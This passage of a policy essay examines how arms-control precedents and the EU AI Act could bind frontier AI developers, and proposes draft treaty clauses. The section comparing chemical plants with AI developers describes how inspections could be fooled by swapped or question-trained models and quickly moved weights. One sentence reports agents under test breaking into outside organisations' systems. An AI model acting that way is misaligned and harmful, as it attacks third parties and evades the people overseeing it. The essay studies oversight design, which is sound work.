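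These 200 inspections took place in 39 states. The OPCW carried out 140 in 2000, and plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Its Director-General warned in March 2026 that travel costs and insecurity might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

Thresholds determine which plants inspectors can visit. A state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of an unlisted chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*). But routine inspections of such plants begin at 200 tonnes, according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. A plant making 50 tonnes is therefore declared but not routinely inspected. Inspectors must also give 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and 120 hours' notice for plants making Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals.

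Any party that suspects another of having an undeclared site can request a challenge inspection anywhere in that party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. No party has ever requested one, although routine inspections of declared plants have become normal. Tucker, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2001 assessment, suggests that the United States had not requested one in Iran, which it publicly accused of making chemical weapons, because it might have had to reveal its intelligence and Iran might have demanded an inspection in return.

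### How the United States narrowed inspections at home

Governments could not make reservations about their companies, so they could limit the treaty's effect only through implementing law. The United States did this in its implementing act of October 1998, eighteen months after ratifying the treaty.

The act lets the president refuse an inspection of "any facility in the United States" if the inspection may threaten national security (U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). The CWC gives governments no such power, but it does let them take less drastic steps to protect secrets during a challenge inspection, such as covering equipment or restricting access to certain rooms. A refusal would probably breach the convention, even though the act allows it.

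The act also forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. Inspectors can still have samples analysed at American laboratories that meet the OPCW's standards. But other governments would then have to trust work done in the country under suspicion, which makes the result less convincing when they most need it.

A third provision exempts some unlisted chemicals, including incidental by-products and waste, from reporting and inspection. The Congressional Research Service says that Congress particularly wanted to spare paper manufacturers, but that critics considered the wording too broad. Tucker finds that the exemption sharply reduced the number of American plants subject to declaration and routine inspection.

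Other protections for companies in the act are easier to reconcile with the convention. The inspection rules in the U.S. Code require an FBI agent to accompany each team but exclude employees of the environmental and workplace safety agencies, so a company need not fear that a chemical weapons inspection will lead to a fine for something else. Inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data "unless required by the Convention", an exception that lets the treaty prevail if inspectors need the data.

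The government must also ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant, and for a challenge inspection this must be a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, which means evidence that somebody has broken the law. A judge could therefore block an inspection that the OPCW had approved. Unlike the president's power to refuse, the warrant requirement has some basis in the treaty, because the CWC's rules on challenge inspections allow for constitutional limits on searches.

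Tucker considers that power the most damaging of the exemptions and reports that India and Russia had begun copying the American provisions. India's law lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on grounds of national security or economic interests (National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention). India's power is narrower than the American one because it does not cover ordinary plants, but broader because it allows economic reasons. The Indian law also bans sending samples abroad (Indian Kanoon).

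The United States filed its industry declaration in May 2000, three years late, and its chemical companies received no routine inspections until then. European companies bore most of the inspection burden, and in 1999 European governments refused further inspections until the United States complied. Tucker also describes American officials defining plant boundaries so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals. Officials insisted on the restrictions while the companies were generally willing to compromise, so not every limit on industrial inspections came from industry.

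The effect resembles that of a reservation, but the other parties have no formal opportunity to object to a domestic law. They can only complain to the OPCW afterwards. No party has requested a challenge inspection, so there has been little occasion to test the president's power, and the provision remains in the U.S. Code.

### The failed biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. From 1995, a group open to all its parties negotiated a protocol to add them. The drafts required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, and allowed visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The drafts' clause on binding people and companies closely followed Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

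In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes could not make it acceptable. It argued that the protocol would not catch violators and would put biological defence work and confidential business information at risk. The negotiations, which required consensus, collapsed. Canada and its partners had completed a landmine treaty without the United States, but no group of governments did the same with this draft, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

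The American pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against routine visits, and its concern had a technical basis. A company's most valuable secret may be the microbe it uses to make a drug and the conditions in which the microbe grows. A rival that obtained a few living cells could grow as many as it needed, which it could not do with a small sample of a chemical.

Supporters replied that inspectors could work without taking such samples. Several governments, including the British, held practice visits to commercial sites and concluded that companies could protect their secrets by controlling access. This suggests that the negotiators could have managed the confidentiality problem. It was harder to answer the argument that visits would prove little, since a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria in days and then sterilise its equipment.

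It is hard to say how much the industry's objections contributed to the failure. The US government had secrets of its own. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed undisclosed US biological defence projects, including the building of a small germ factory from commercial parts. The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms control treaties. Industry's opposition probably made rejection easier, because no powerful American business group was asking for the protocol.

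The chemical industry, by contrast, had helped to negotiate the CWC and supported its ratification. The convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with states outside it, so American producers would have lost export sales if the United States had stayed out. The biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable commercial benefit.

### How far chemical plants resemble AI developers

AI inspections would most resemble chemical inspections in the choice of sites. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. These are at least as easy to find as chemical plants. Frontier developers are also few, while the OPCW has to spread its 200 yearly inspections across thousands of declared plants. Inspectors could visit every developer each year or be stationed there permanently, as OPCW inspectors were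 at plants destroying chemical weapons.

Inspectors would learn less from a data centre than from a chemical plant, because the same chips can train a frontier model, forecast the weather or answer customers' questions. Unlike a chemical company, which usually knows what its plant makes, a firm that rents out computing may not know what its customers are training. Inspectors would need records of how customers used the chips, and a developer could divide its work between data centres in several countries.

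Chemical inspectors also know what to look for. The schedules name substances, and instruments can identify them in a sample. AI has no equivalent list, because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. The CWC also prohibits using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the schedules list it. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General applied this rule to the toxin epibatidine, after five European governments concluded that it had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. An AI treaty could adopt a similarly general ban on harmful uses, but routine inspections would still need a trigger that can be measured in advance, such as the amount of computation used in training.

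The largest difference concerns samples. An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, so a copy of the weights is a copy of the complete product. If inspectors took a copy of the newest model from Palimar, the invented Kestrian developer, anyone who stole it could run the model without paying for the training. In this respect a frontier developer is more like a drug company with a valuable microbe than like a chemical plant. A ban on sending samples abroad weakened chemical inspections, but it would be a sensible precaution for weights.

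Inspectors could test the model on the developer's own computers and take away only the results. The OPCW similarly protects trade secrets by setting its instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the convention. The method works less well for AI because chemicals behave the same during an inspection, but a developer could give inspectors a weaker version of its model or train the model on their questions after seeing them. Inspectors would therefore need a way to confirm that they were testing the model the company used, and would have to keep their tests secret.

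AI developers could also conceal evidence faster than chemical companies can. A chemical company cannot move a plant in the 48 or 120 hours before an inspection, and traces may remain after it cleans the equipment. A developer could copy a model's weights to another site and delete the originals in much less time. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine training records, internal test results and logs of access to the weights. Much of that is research data, which the American chemical law puts off limits unless the treaty requires access. Under a similar rule, an AI treaty that did not expressly require access to research records could leave inspectors with little evidence to examine.

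National security would also be a more frequent obstacle. Few chemical companies make anything an intelligence service would want to keep secret, but a frontier model that does office work may also be useful for cyber operations. A government with a power like the American president's to refuse inspections could invoke it for most of the important sites. Because so few companies develop these models, a single refusal could remove a large share of the world's most capable ones from inspection, while a refusal at one of thousands of chemical plants would remove very little.

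## Which frontier developers a treaty reaches

There are few enough frontier developers to run the four-link test on each one. The table below covers eleven: seven with American owners, three Chinese companies and one French. It gives each home state's position on the Framework Convention as Overheid.nl listed it on 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified by then, so the table also shows what each company offers in the EU.

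| Developer | Home state | Home state's position | Offered in the EU | Link that fails at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Signed, not ratified | ChatGPT | Home state is not a party |
| Anthropic | United States | Signed, not ratified | Claude | Home state is not a party |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom, with an American parent | Both signed, neither ratified | Gemini | Neither state is a party |
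| Meta | United States | Signed, not ratified | Meta AI, an assistant in its apps | Home state is not a party |
| xAI (SpaceX) | United States | Signed, not ratified | Grok | Home state is not a party |
| Microsoft | United States | Signed, not ratified | Copilot and cloud services | Home state is not a party |
| Amazon | United States | Signed, not ratified | Models through its cloud service | Home state is not a party |
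| Mistral | France | Not a signatory itself, but the EU has ratified | Its full range | Treaty is not yet in force |
| DeepSeek | China | Not a signatory | Chatbot and downloadable models | Home state is not a party |
| Alibaba | China | Not a signatory | Cloud services and downloadable models | Home state is not a party |
| Moonshot | China | Not a signatory | Downloadable models | Home state is not a party |

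The convention reached none of these companies in October 2026 because it was not in force. Once it is, Mistral will be the first developer covered in its home country. Techzine's *Microsoft and Mistral expand AI collaboration in Europe* describes Mistral as a French company. France has not signed in its own right, but EU law binds member states to agreements the EU concludes, and the AI Act applies directly in France. All four links would then hold for the models Mistral sells.

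Google DeepMind is based in London and belongs to an American group, so it has two home states. British ratification would put its London offices and staff in the territory of a treaty party. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom relies on existing sectoral regulators for AI, so the immediate effect would probably be small.

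If the United States ratified, the first link would be complete for the other six American companies at once, and for Google DeepMind through its parent. The fourth link would still be weak without a general federal AI statute, although Prabhakar and colleagues find that many of the binding rules for particular uses come from state laws.

China could join the convention only by invitation, because it took no part in the negotiations. Under Article 31, the Committee of Ministers may invite such a state once the treaty is in force, with the unanimous consent of the parties, so any one party could keep China out. The preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), also states the aim of extending cooperation to states "that share the same values", which an opponent of Chinese membership could cite.

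### Where the computing power is

A count of companies gives Moonshot the same weight as Google. Computing power is a better measure of how much frontier development happens on each state's territory.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI computing clusters. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the total performance in the dataset, China about 15%, and all other countries, including the EU's members, about 10%. Companies owned roughly 80% of the performance, up from 40% in 2019.

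These figures are rough. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and companies have added a lot of capacity since. Prabhakar and colleagues also note that public sources rarely list every private cluster or show how fully owners use them. Still, the American lead in the data is so large that better coverage would probably not change the order.

If the treaty entered into force with only the EU and a few small European states, its parties would host less than a tenth of this computing power. If all 21 signatories ratified, they would host between 75% and 85%, almost entirely because of the United States. China's 15% would remain outside, and that share understates how much its absence matters. Prabhakar and colleagues report that independent assessments in mid-2026 put the leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the best closed American models.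 A safety rule that bound every American developer and no Chinese one might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by less than a year.

### Location and market access

International law gives states wide freedom to regulate companies that operate on their territory or want to sell there, and lets them regulate their own nationals abroad. Enforcement is much more limited, because officials may not search an office or seize equipment in another country without that country's consent.

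A government has the strongest powers over companies that operate on its territory. It can question staff, inspect a data centre and order a company to stop a training run, even if the company has no customers there. The company's presence there may be a data centre rather than a head office. Microsoft, for example, agreed in 2025 to rent AI computing capacity at Narvik in northern Norway. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's chapters to private companies, so if it ratified the convention, AI work at Narvik would take place in a country that had accepted the full set of principles. The research exemption would still cover most training there.

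American firms also face domestic controls independent of any treaty, such as California's 2025 law on frontier developers and federal restrictions on exporting advanced chips.

A government can make compliance a condition of sale in its market, whatever the seller's nationality, and can fine companies that don't comply or exclude their products. This suits the EU, which hosts little frontier computing but offers developers a market of about 450 million people. It also suits products that a company trains once and sells everywhere, since meeting the strictest major market's rules for all customers is often cheaper than maintaining different versions.

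The weakness is that a company can decline to sell. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, the licence did not allow individuals and companies based in the EU to use them directly, although they could still use products that others had built with them. A large market also doesn't help if the country's law has no penalties. Japan has signed the Framework Convention and most of the eleven developers would want to sell there, but its 2025 AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure.

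### What the AI Act requires of foreign developers

The AI Act reaches developers through the EU market, because Article 2 applies it to any provider that places a general-purpose model there, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. In July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said this includes offering access through a chatbot or programming interface and uploading a model to a public repository for download. A free model from Moonshot can therefore count as placed on the market.

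Under the same guidelines, if a developer has clearly barred use of its model in the EU but another firm builds the model into a system that it sells there, that firm becomes the model's provider. The duties then fall on a company the Commission can probably reach, though that company may know little about how the developer trained the model.

The main duties are these:

- Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content (Article 53).
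- A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing its model on the market. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers to the Commission's AI Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office (Article 54).
- A provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft (Articles 52 and 55).

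Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, do not need a representative or most of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. This exception matters for Chinese developers. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to pretrain its V3 model, a figure that Prabhakar and colleagues cite. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the computation at roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the Act's threshold for systemic risk. V3 was among the strongest open models when released in December 2024. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold, but until it does, a developer that trains a strong open model with relatively little computation can stay within the lighter rules.

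The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself through a programming interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly turnover, or €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million, so a developer that gives its models away can still be fined. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

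These powers work best against the American companies, which have European subsidiaries and large European revenues. The Commission cannot collect a fine in Hangzhou or retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded. An Italian data protection case involving DeepSeek illustrates the problem. In January 2025 the company told the country's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European legislation did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. That could hinder the company's app, but it had no effect on anyone running DeepSeek's model on their own computer.

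The EU passed the AI Act before it ratified the Framework Convention, and the Act would apply to all these companies even without the convention. Ratification adds a promise to other states. Once the treaty is in force, if the EU weakened the Act, it would have to show the other parties that its remaining law still applied the chapters to private companies, as it has declared it will. How much that promise adds depends on whether the other parties would complain, and most of them will probably have weaker laws of their own.

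### Models that never reach the EU market

The market route does not cover a model that a company trains in California and uses only in its own offices, however capable, or one that a developer offers only to American customers.

According to Recital 97 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. The model should not count if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and if the rights of people in the EU are not affected.

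Much depends on the meaning of "essential". If a developer's staff use an unreleased model to write and check the code that runs the chatbot Europeans use, the Commission could argue that the model is essential to the service. The developer would reply that its engineers could write the code themselves, more slowly. That reply gets weaker as the developer delegates more work to the model. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law, and a court might hesitate to extend the market rules to a model that no customer has used.

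A developer might also use a large internal model to generate training data for a smaller one. If it sells the smaller model in the EU, the Act applies to that model, and under Recital 111 the computation used to generate the data counts towards the systemic-risk threshold. The Act does not apply to the larger model. Regulators would learn something about the larger model from the smaller one's documentation, but they could not order tests of it on that basis.

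The Act's rules for AI systems go somewhat further than its rules for models, because they also cover a provider or user outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. An American firm that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants for an employer in Frankfurt would fall under those rules even if the model stayed in California. The rules do not cover research staff who ask the same model to design its successor.

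The rules treat competitors unevenly. Mistral's use of its own finished system in Paris can count as putting it into service in the EU, but Anthropic's use of its own in San Francisco cannot. The EU can leave the San Francisco work unregulated without breaching the Framework Convention, because that work is outside its territory. Europeans may still be affected, as when agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. Those incidents prompted the Commission's inquiries.

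### Working through a state outside the treaty

Most frontier developers do not need to avoid the Framework Convention, because their home states are not parties to it. A stricter treaty with wider membership would give them a reason to look for a state that had not joined. Deep-sea mining shows how a company can use such a state without moving its operations.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declares the minerals of the international seabed to be the common heritage of mankind. It has about 170 parties, not including the United States. A company that wants to explore or mine needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from a party to the convention. The authority has issued exploration contracts but has not finished its rules for commercial mining.

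The Metals Company, based in Vancouver, wants to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. It holds exploration contracts through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. In March 2025, after years of waiting for international mining rules, it announced that it would seek permission from the United States instead. Congress had passed a law in 1980 as an interim measure until a treaty took effect for the United States. The law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to mine the international seabed.

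President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 to speed up such permits. Five days later the company's American subsidiary applied to mine about 25,000 square kilometres and to explore about 200,000 more. In January 2026 NOAA merged the exploration and mining procedures into one, and the company filed a new application that raised the mining area to about 65,000 square kilometres. NOAA had not issued a permit by the end of that month. The 1980 law requires it to publish an environmental impact statement and hold public hearings first.

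The Metals Company only had to create a company in a state that would license it, and did not have to move its ship, its staff or the minerals. It is disputed whether the treaty's rules still apply to it there. The Seabed Authority's secretary-general and many governments consider the ban on mining outside the authority's system customary law that binds every state. The United States regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, open to any state that has not given it up by treaty. AI treaties are too new to have produced customary law, so a state that hosted a developer avoiding such a treaty would not have to win this argument.

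The parties still have some leverage. In July 2025 the Seabed Authority's council asked its legal and technical experts to examine whether contractors were complying with their obligations, which put the company's contracts at risk. The Nauru contract was due to expire in July 2026 anyway. Article 137 of the law of the sea convention also forbids parties to recognise rights over minerals that anyone obtains outside its rules. This could cause problems for the company's partners, which include Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland, and a smelter in Japan. Both countries are parties, and a US permit cannot oblige either government to let its companies handle the nodules.

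In 2011, answering a question that arose from a proposal by Nauru, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea warned of a related danger, that companies might seek out "sponsoring States 'of convenience'". It held that every sponsoring state, rich or poor, owes the same duty to supervise its contractors. The warning concerned parties to the treaty with weak regulators, and the chamber could do nothing about states that were not parties.

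An AI developer could do the same at lower cost. Mistral, for example, could set up an American subsidiary, rent computing power in Texas and train its next model there. A treaty that covered only activity on its parties' territory would not apply to that training. Under a law like the AI Act, moving would achieve little if Mistral wanted to sell the model in Europe, because the duties depend on where the customers are. Parties can therefore discourage relocation by regulating what enters their markets, as trade limits on non-parties did for ozone-depleting chemicals.

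Market rules have less force against a developer whose strongest model is for its own use or for a government. A mining company must eventually sell its metal, and most buyers and smelters are in states that have joined the law of the sea convention. A developer, by contrast, can profit from a model it never sells, for example by using it to trade shares, design drugs or build better models. Only the state where the developer or its computers are located could then act, and if that state had not joined the treaty, the treaty would not reach the developer.

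### Promises that companies sign themselves

In the autumn of 2026 several frontier developers signed commitments of their own.

| | White House accord | Microsoft's agreement with the Council of Europe | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | October 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Signatories among the eleven developers | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
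| Main promise | Internal controls, internal and external audits, board oversight | Cooperation on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, keep the means to shut models down |
| Who can act on a breach | The White House, by political pressure | The two signatories | Nobody has a formal role |

Seven of the eleven developers signed the accord or the Paris Call. Amazon and the three Chinese companies signed neither. Amazon did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and in December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance.

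The Paris Call, which both governments and companies signed, goes into the most detail. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) starts from the view that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the full text and lists nine states and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch government's list. Some governments may have signed after the first announcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

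Its wording separates promises from acknowledgments. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control. They only "acknowledge" the danger that users will strip the safeguards from open models, and "recognize" the importance of continuous risk management and of reporting lines that protect their own researchers. The promise to support independent evaluation has three qualifications, the last of which is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets outsiders test its models on its own terms could argue that it complies.

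The shutdown promise is the strongest part because it applies "during training and internal use". The Framework Convention exempts most of that activity, and the AI Act does not cover it outside the EU. Four developers have promised more on shutdown than any treaty or EU rule could require of them.

All signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. This requires little of a company whose country has no such standards, but the United States may soon have some. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that the six companies in the White House accord had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. If those standards count as established or recognised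 by a national authority, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed both documents, have promised in Paris to comply with them.

The accord has four layers of controls and audits, and its sixth signatory is the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. The phrase "morally binding" in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) makes it sound stronger than it is, because Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, finds that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

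That judgement is fair to the text but leaves out the government's informal power. The companies want federal contracts, export licences and favourable treatment from regulators, so a president would have ways to punish a breach. But the president could also ignore it, and the other signatories would then have no remedy. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. If Congress enacted them, they would become the kind of implementing law that the fourth link requires, though there would be no treaty for them to implement.

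Microsoft's agreement is the only one of the three with the organisation behind the Framework Convention. *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* (Daws, 2026) reports that it was signed in Strasbourg on 7 October. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Microsoft and several other technology companies had also exchanged letters on cooperation with the organisation in 2017. An agreement of this kind does not make Microsoft subject to the convention's chapters, and the convention's parties have no part in enforcing the agreement. Microsoft's home state has signed the convention but still not ratified it. The agreement may be useful for sharing expertise, but it is not a way round the first link.

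The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a fourth kind of company commitment, and it differs from the others because a law supports it. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do not sign must show this by other means. When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Meta had refused to sign, but its duties come from the Act and still apply.

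Outside the EU, ordinary law can sometimes make a voluntary promise enforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often brought cases over broken privacy promises. A developer that advertised outside audits but never had them done would run a similar risk. Vague commitments are hard to enforce this way because it is difficult to show that a company broke a promise to do what is "appropriate".

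Voluntary commitments could also affect what a treaty requires. If the United States ratified the Framework Convention and chose "other appropriate measures" for private companies, it could name the White House accord as one of them, since the explanatory report allows voluntary measures. The treaty's protection against risks from American developers would then rest largely on promises that the companies could withdraw and that Amazon and Microsoft have not made.

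## Drafting a treaty that covers frontier developers

Whether a treaty covers private developers depends on a few clauses, most of them late in the text, among the provisions on ratification and amendment. Suppose governments are negotiating a treaty whose Articles 5 to 9 require developers to test frontier models and accept inspections. Several clauses would make it harder for a state to join without binding its companies, but each would also deter some states from joining.

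### Reservations, opt-outs and reasons

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea bans reservations and adds that a state's declarations may not exclude or modify the convention's legal effect. An AI treaty could also settle what happens if a state ignores the ban:

> No State may make a reservation to this Treaty. A declaration that purports to exclude or modify the effect of any provision is void, and the State that made it remains bound by the whole Treaty.

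The second sentence would settle in advance the dispute over invalid reservations between the Human Rights Committee and the American, British and French governments. The clause would also rule out a reservation like the American one on private conduct. It would make joining harder for countries whose legislatures like to attach conditions, above all the United States, although the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention despite a similar ban. A government could still join and then pass a weak implementing law, as Congress did with chemical inspections. It could also negotiate an exemption into the treaty text, which a ban on reservations would not affect.

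If some governments insist on a choice over private companies, negotiators can still decide what happens to a state that does nothing and how long the choice lasts:

> This Treaty applies to public and private developers. When ratifying, a State may declare that Articles 5 to 9 do not yet apply to private developers. The declaration expires after two years. A State may not renew it, or make another after withdrawing.

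The evidence on defaults suggests that this clause would bind more states than an opt-in clause. But a government with leading developers would probably opt out anyway, so the exemption's expiry date matters more than the default. The clause's last sentence would stop a state from leaving and rejoining with a reservation, as Iceland did with the whaling convention. A state could still withdraw permanently when its exemption ends. It could also delay ratifying, which would do it no harm unless the treaty put non-parties at a disadvantage.

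Developers would also have a reason to train their largest models before the exemption expired. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem. It contains a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI much more capable than humans. By the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded its proposed training limit. The draft leaves those models in use, partly because developers have published the weights of many of them, but bans further training of any such model above 10²³ operations. A treaty with an expiring opt-out would need a comparable rule, or a developer could keep improving an exempt model indefinitely.

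The treaty could also make governments explain themselves:

> A State that makes a declaration shall publish a statement that gives its reasons, names the developers it exempts and lists the laws that apply to them instead. It shall update the statement every year. The Conference of the Parties shall review each statement in public. A declaration without a current statement lapses.

Under the Framework Convention, Ukraine could choose "other appropriate measures" without naming any, but this clause would not allow that. Under the clause's last sentence, a state would also lose its exemption if its ministry forgot to update the statement. This clause would probably deter fewer states than the others, though some would refuse to name developers that do secret work. A government could evade it by repeating the same bland reasons every year, since the conference could criticise them but not reject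 them. Letting the conference reject them would prevent this, but governments that wanted to keep their discretion would then be less likely to join.

### Binding every developer on the territory

The fourth link of the four-link test, implementing law, needs its own clause:

> Each Party shall require by law, with effective penalties, every developer that trains or uses a covered model in the Party's territory, or directs such work from there, to comply with Articles 5 to 9. This obligation applies regardless of who owns the developer and whether it supplies the model to others.

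The words "by law" exclude a purely voluntary code. The reference to use, together with the last phrase, covers models that a company keeps for its own staff. The Framework Convention may exempt such models as research. The words on directing work would cover Mistral if its Paris office ran a training project in Texas.

Scher and colleagues have a shorter equivalent in Article IV of their draft, where each party agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct training runs" above 10²⁴ operations. "Any entity" includes companies, universities and government laboratories, and the draft has no opt-out for private firms. The commentary's precedent for binding private industry is the American law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law did bind chemical companies, but it is an awkward model because it also lets the president refuse inspections.

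The clause would be hardest to accept for the United States, which has the most developers. The country would probably need an act of Congress to comply, and an administration that could not get one would have to stay out of the treaty or ratify it knowing that the country would be in breach.

A government could comply on paper by defining "covered model" narrowly. National definitions already vary widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 define general-purpose AI for regulatory purposes. Only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. The other 15 define it by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. If the treaty left the definition to domestic law, two parties could each bind "every developer" and cover quite different companies. The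 definition therefore belongs in the treaty, so the parties must be able to revise it.

### When the treaty starts

A government that restrains its own developers wants to know that its rivals will do the same. Negotiators can delay the treaty's start until enough of the industry is inside:

> This Treaty enters into force 90 days after ratification by States that together host at least 80 per cent of frontier computing power, as listed in Annex B. Ratifying States may agree to apply it among themselves before then.

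The percentage of computing power required for the treaty to start determines who has a veto. On rough 2025 figures, the United States hosts 75% of computing power, China 15% and all other countries 10%. The United States would have a veto under any requirement above 25%, the share hosted by China and the rest combined. China would have one only above 85%, so the treaty could start without it under an 80% rule but not under a 90% rule.

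A treaty that cannot take effect until particular states ratify it may never enter into force, and those states can demand concessions for ratifying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected it in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the EU had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization.

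A state that wanted to block an AI treaty could also dispute the figures, since no complete public count of AI chips exists. Listing the shares in an annex would prevent that argument after signature, but the numbers would soon go out of date. The second sentence of the clause limits the damage from a long wait by letting willing states begin without the others.

### Limits on states outside

A treaty with no consequences for outsiders invites developers to move, as the seabed mining case suggests. The parties could restrict what outsiders need:

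> No Party shall allow the export of AI chips, or the rental of computing power above the limit in Annex A, to a State or territory outside this Treaty or to a developer based there, unless the Conference finds that it meets the Treaty's standards.

The proposal by Scher and colleagues would similarly apply "a presumption of denial" to sales of chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties. Non-parties could still rent chips located in member states, under monitoring, but the commentary suggests that the parties could end this too and cut off access to AI models. Such limits could work because the supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs.

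Taiwan could hardly ratify the treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The words "or territory" and the exception for outsiders that meet the standards would allow this.

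Trade limits helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol, but the main producers had joined that treaty. If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty, the limits would mostly hurt the parties, whose companies buy American chips and rent American computing power. A ban on selling outsiders' models in the parties' markets would do the same. The EU could exclude every American model, but its businesses would lose tools that their competitors have. China, which makes some of its own chips, could also withstand a ban better than most countries.

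A company outside the treaty could set up a subsidiary in a member state and rent computing power through it. Cloud providers would therefore have to identify their customers and report large users, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends. Smuggling would remain possible, though a few hundred chips are easier to smuggle than the tens of thousands that a frontier model requires.

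### Keeping thresholds current

Amendments that bind unless a party objects are standard in environmental treaties. For AI, the right to object would need a time limit:

> The Conference may change a threshold in Annex A by a two-thirds vote. The change binds each Party after 60 days unless that Party objects within that time. An objection expires after one year.

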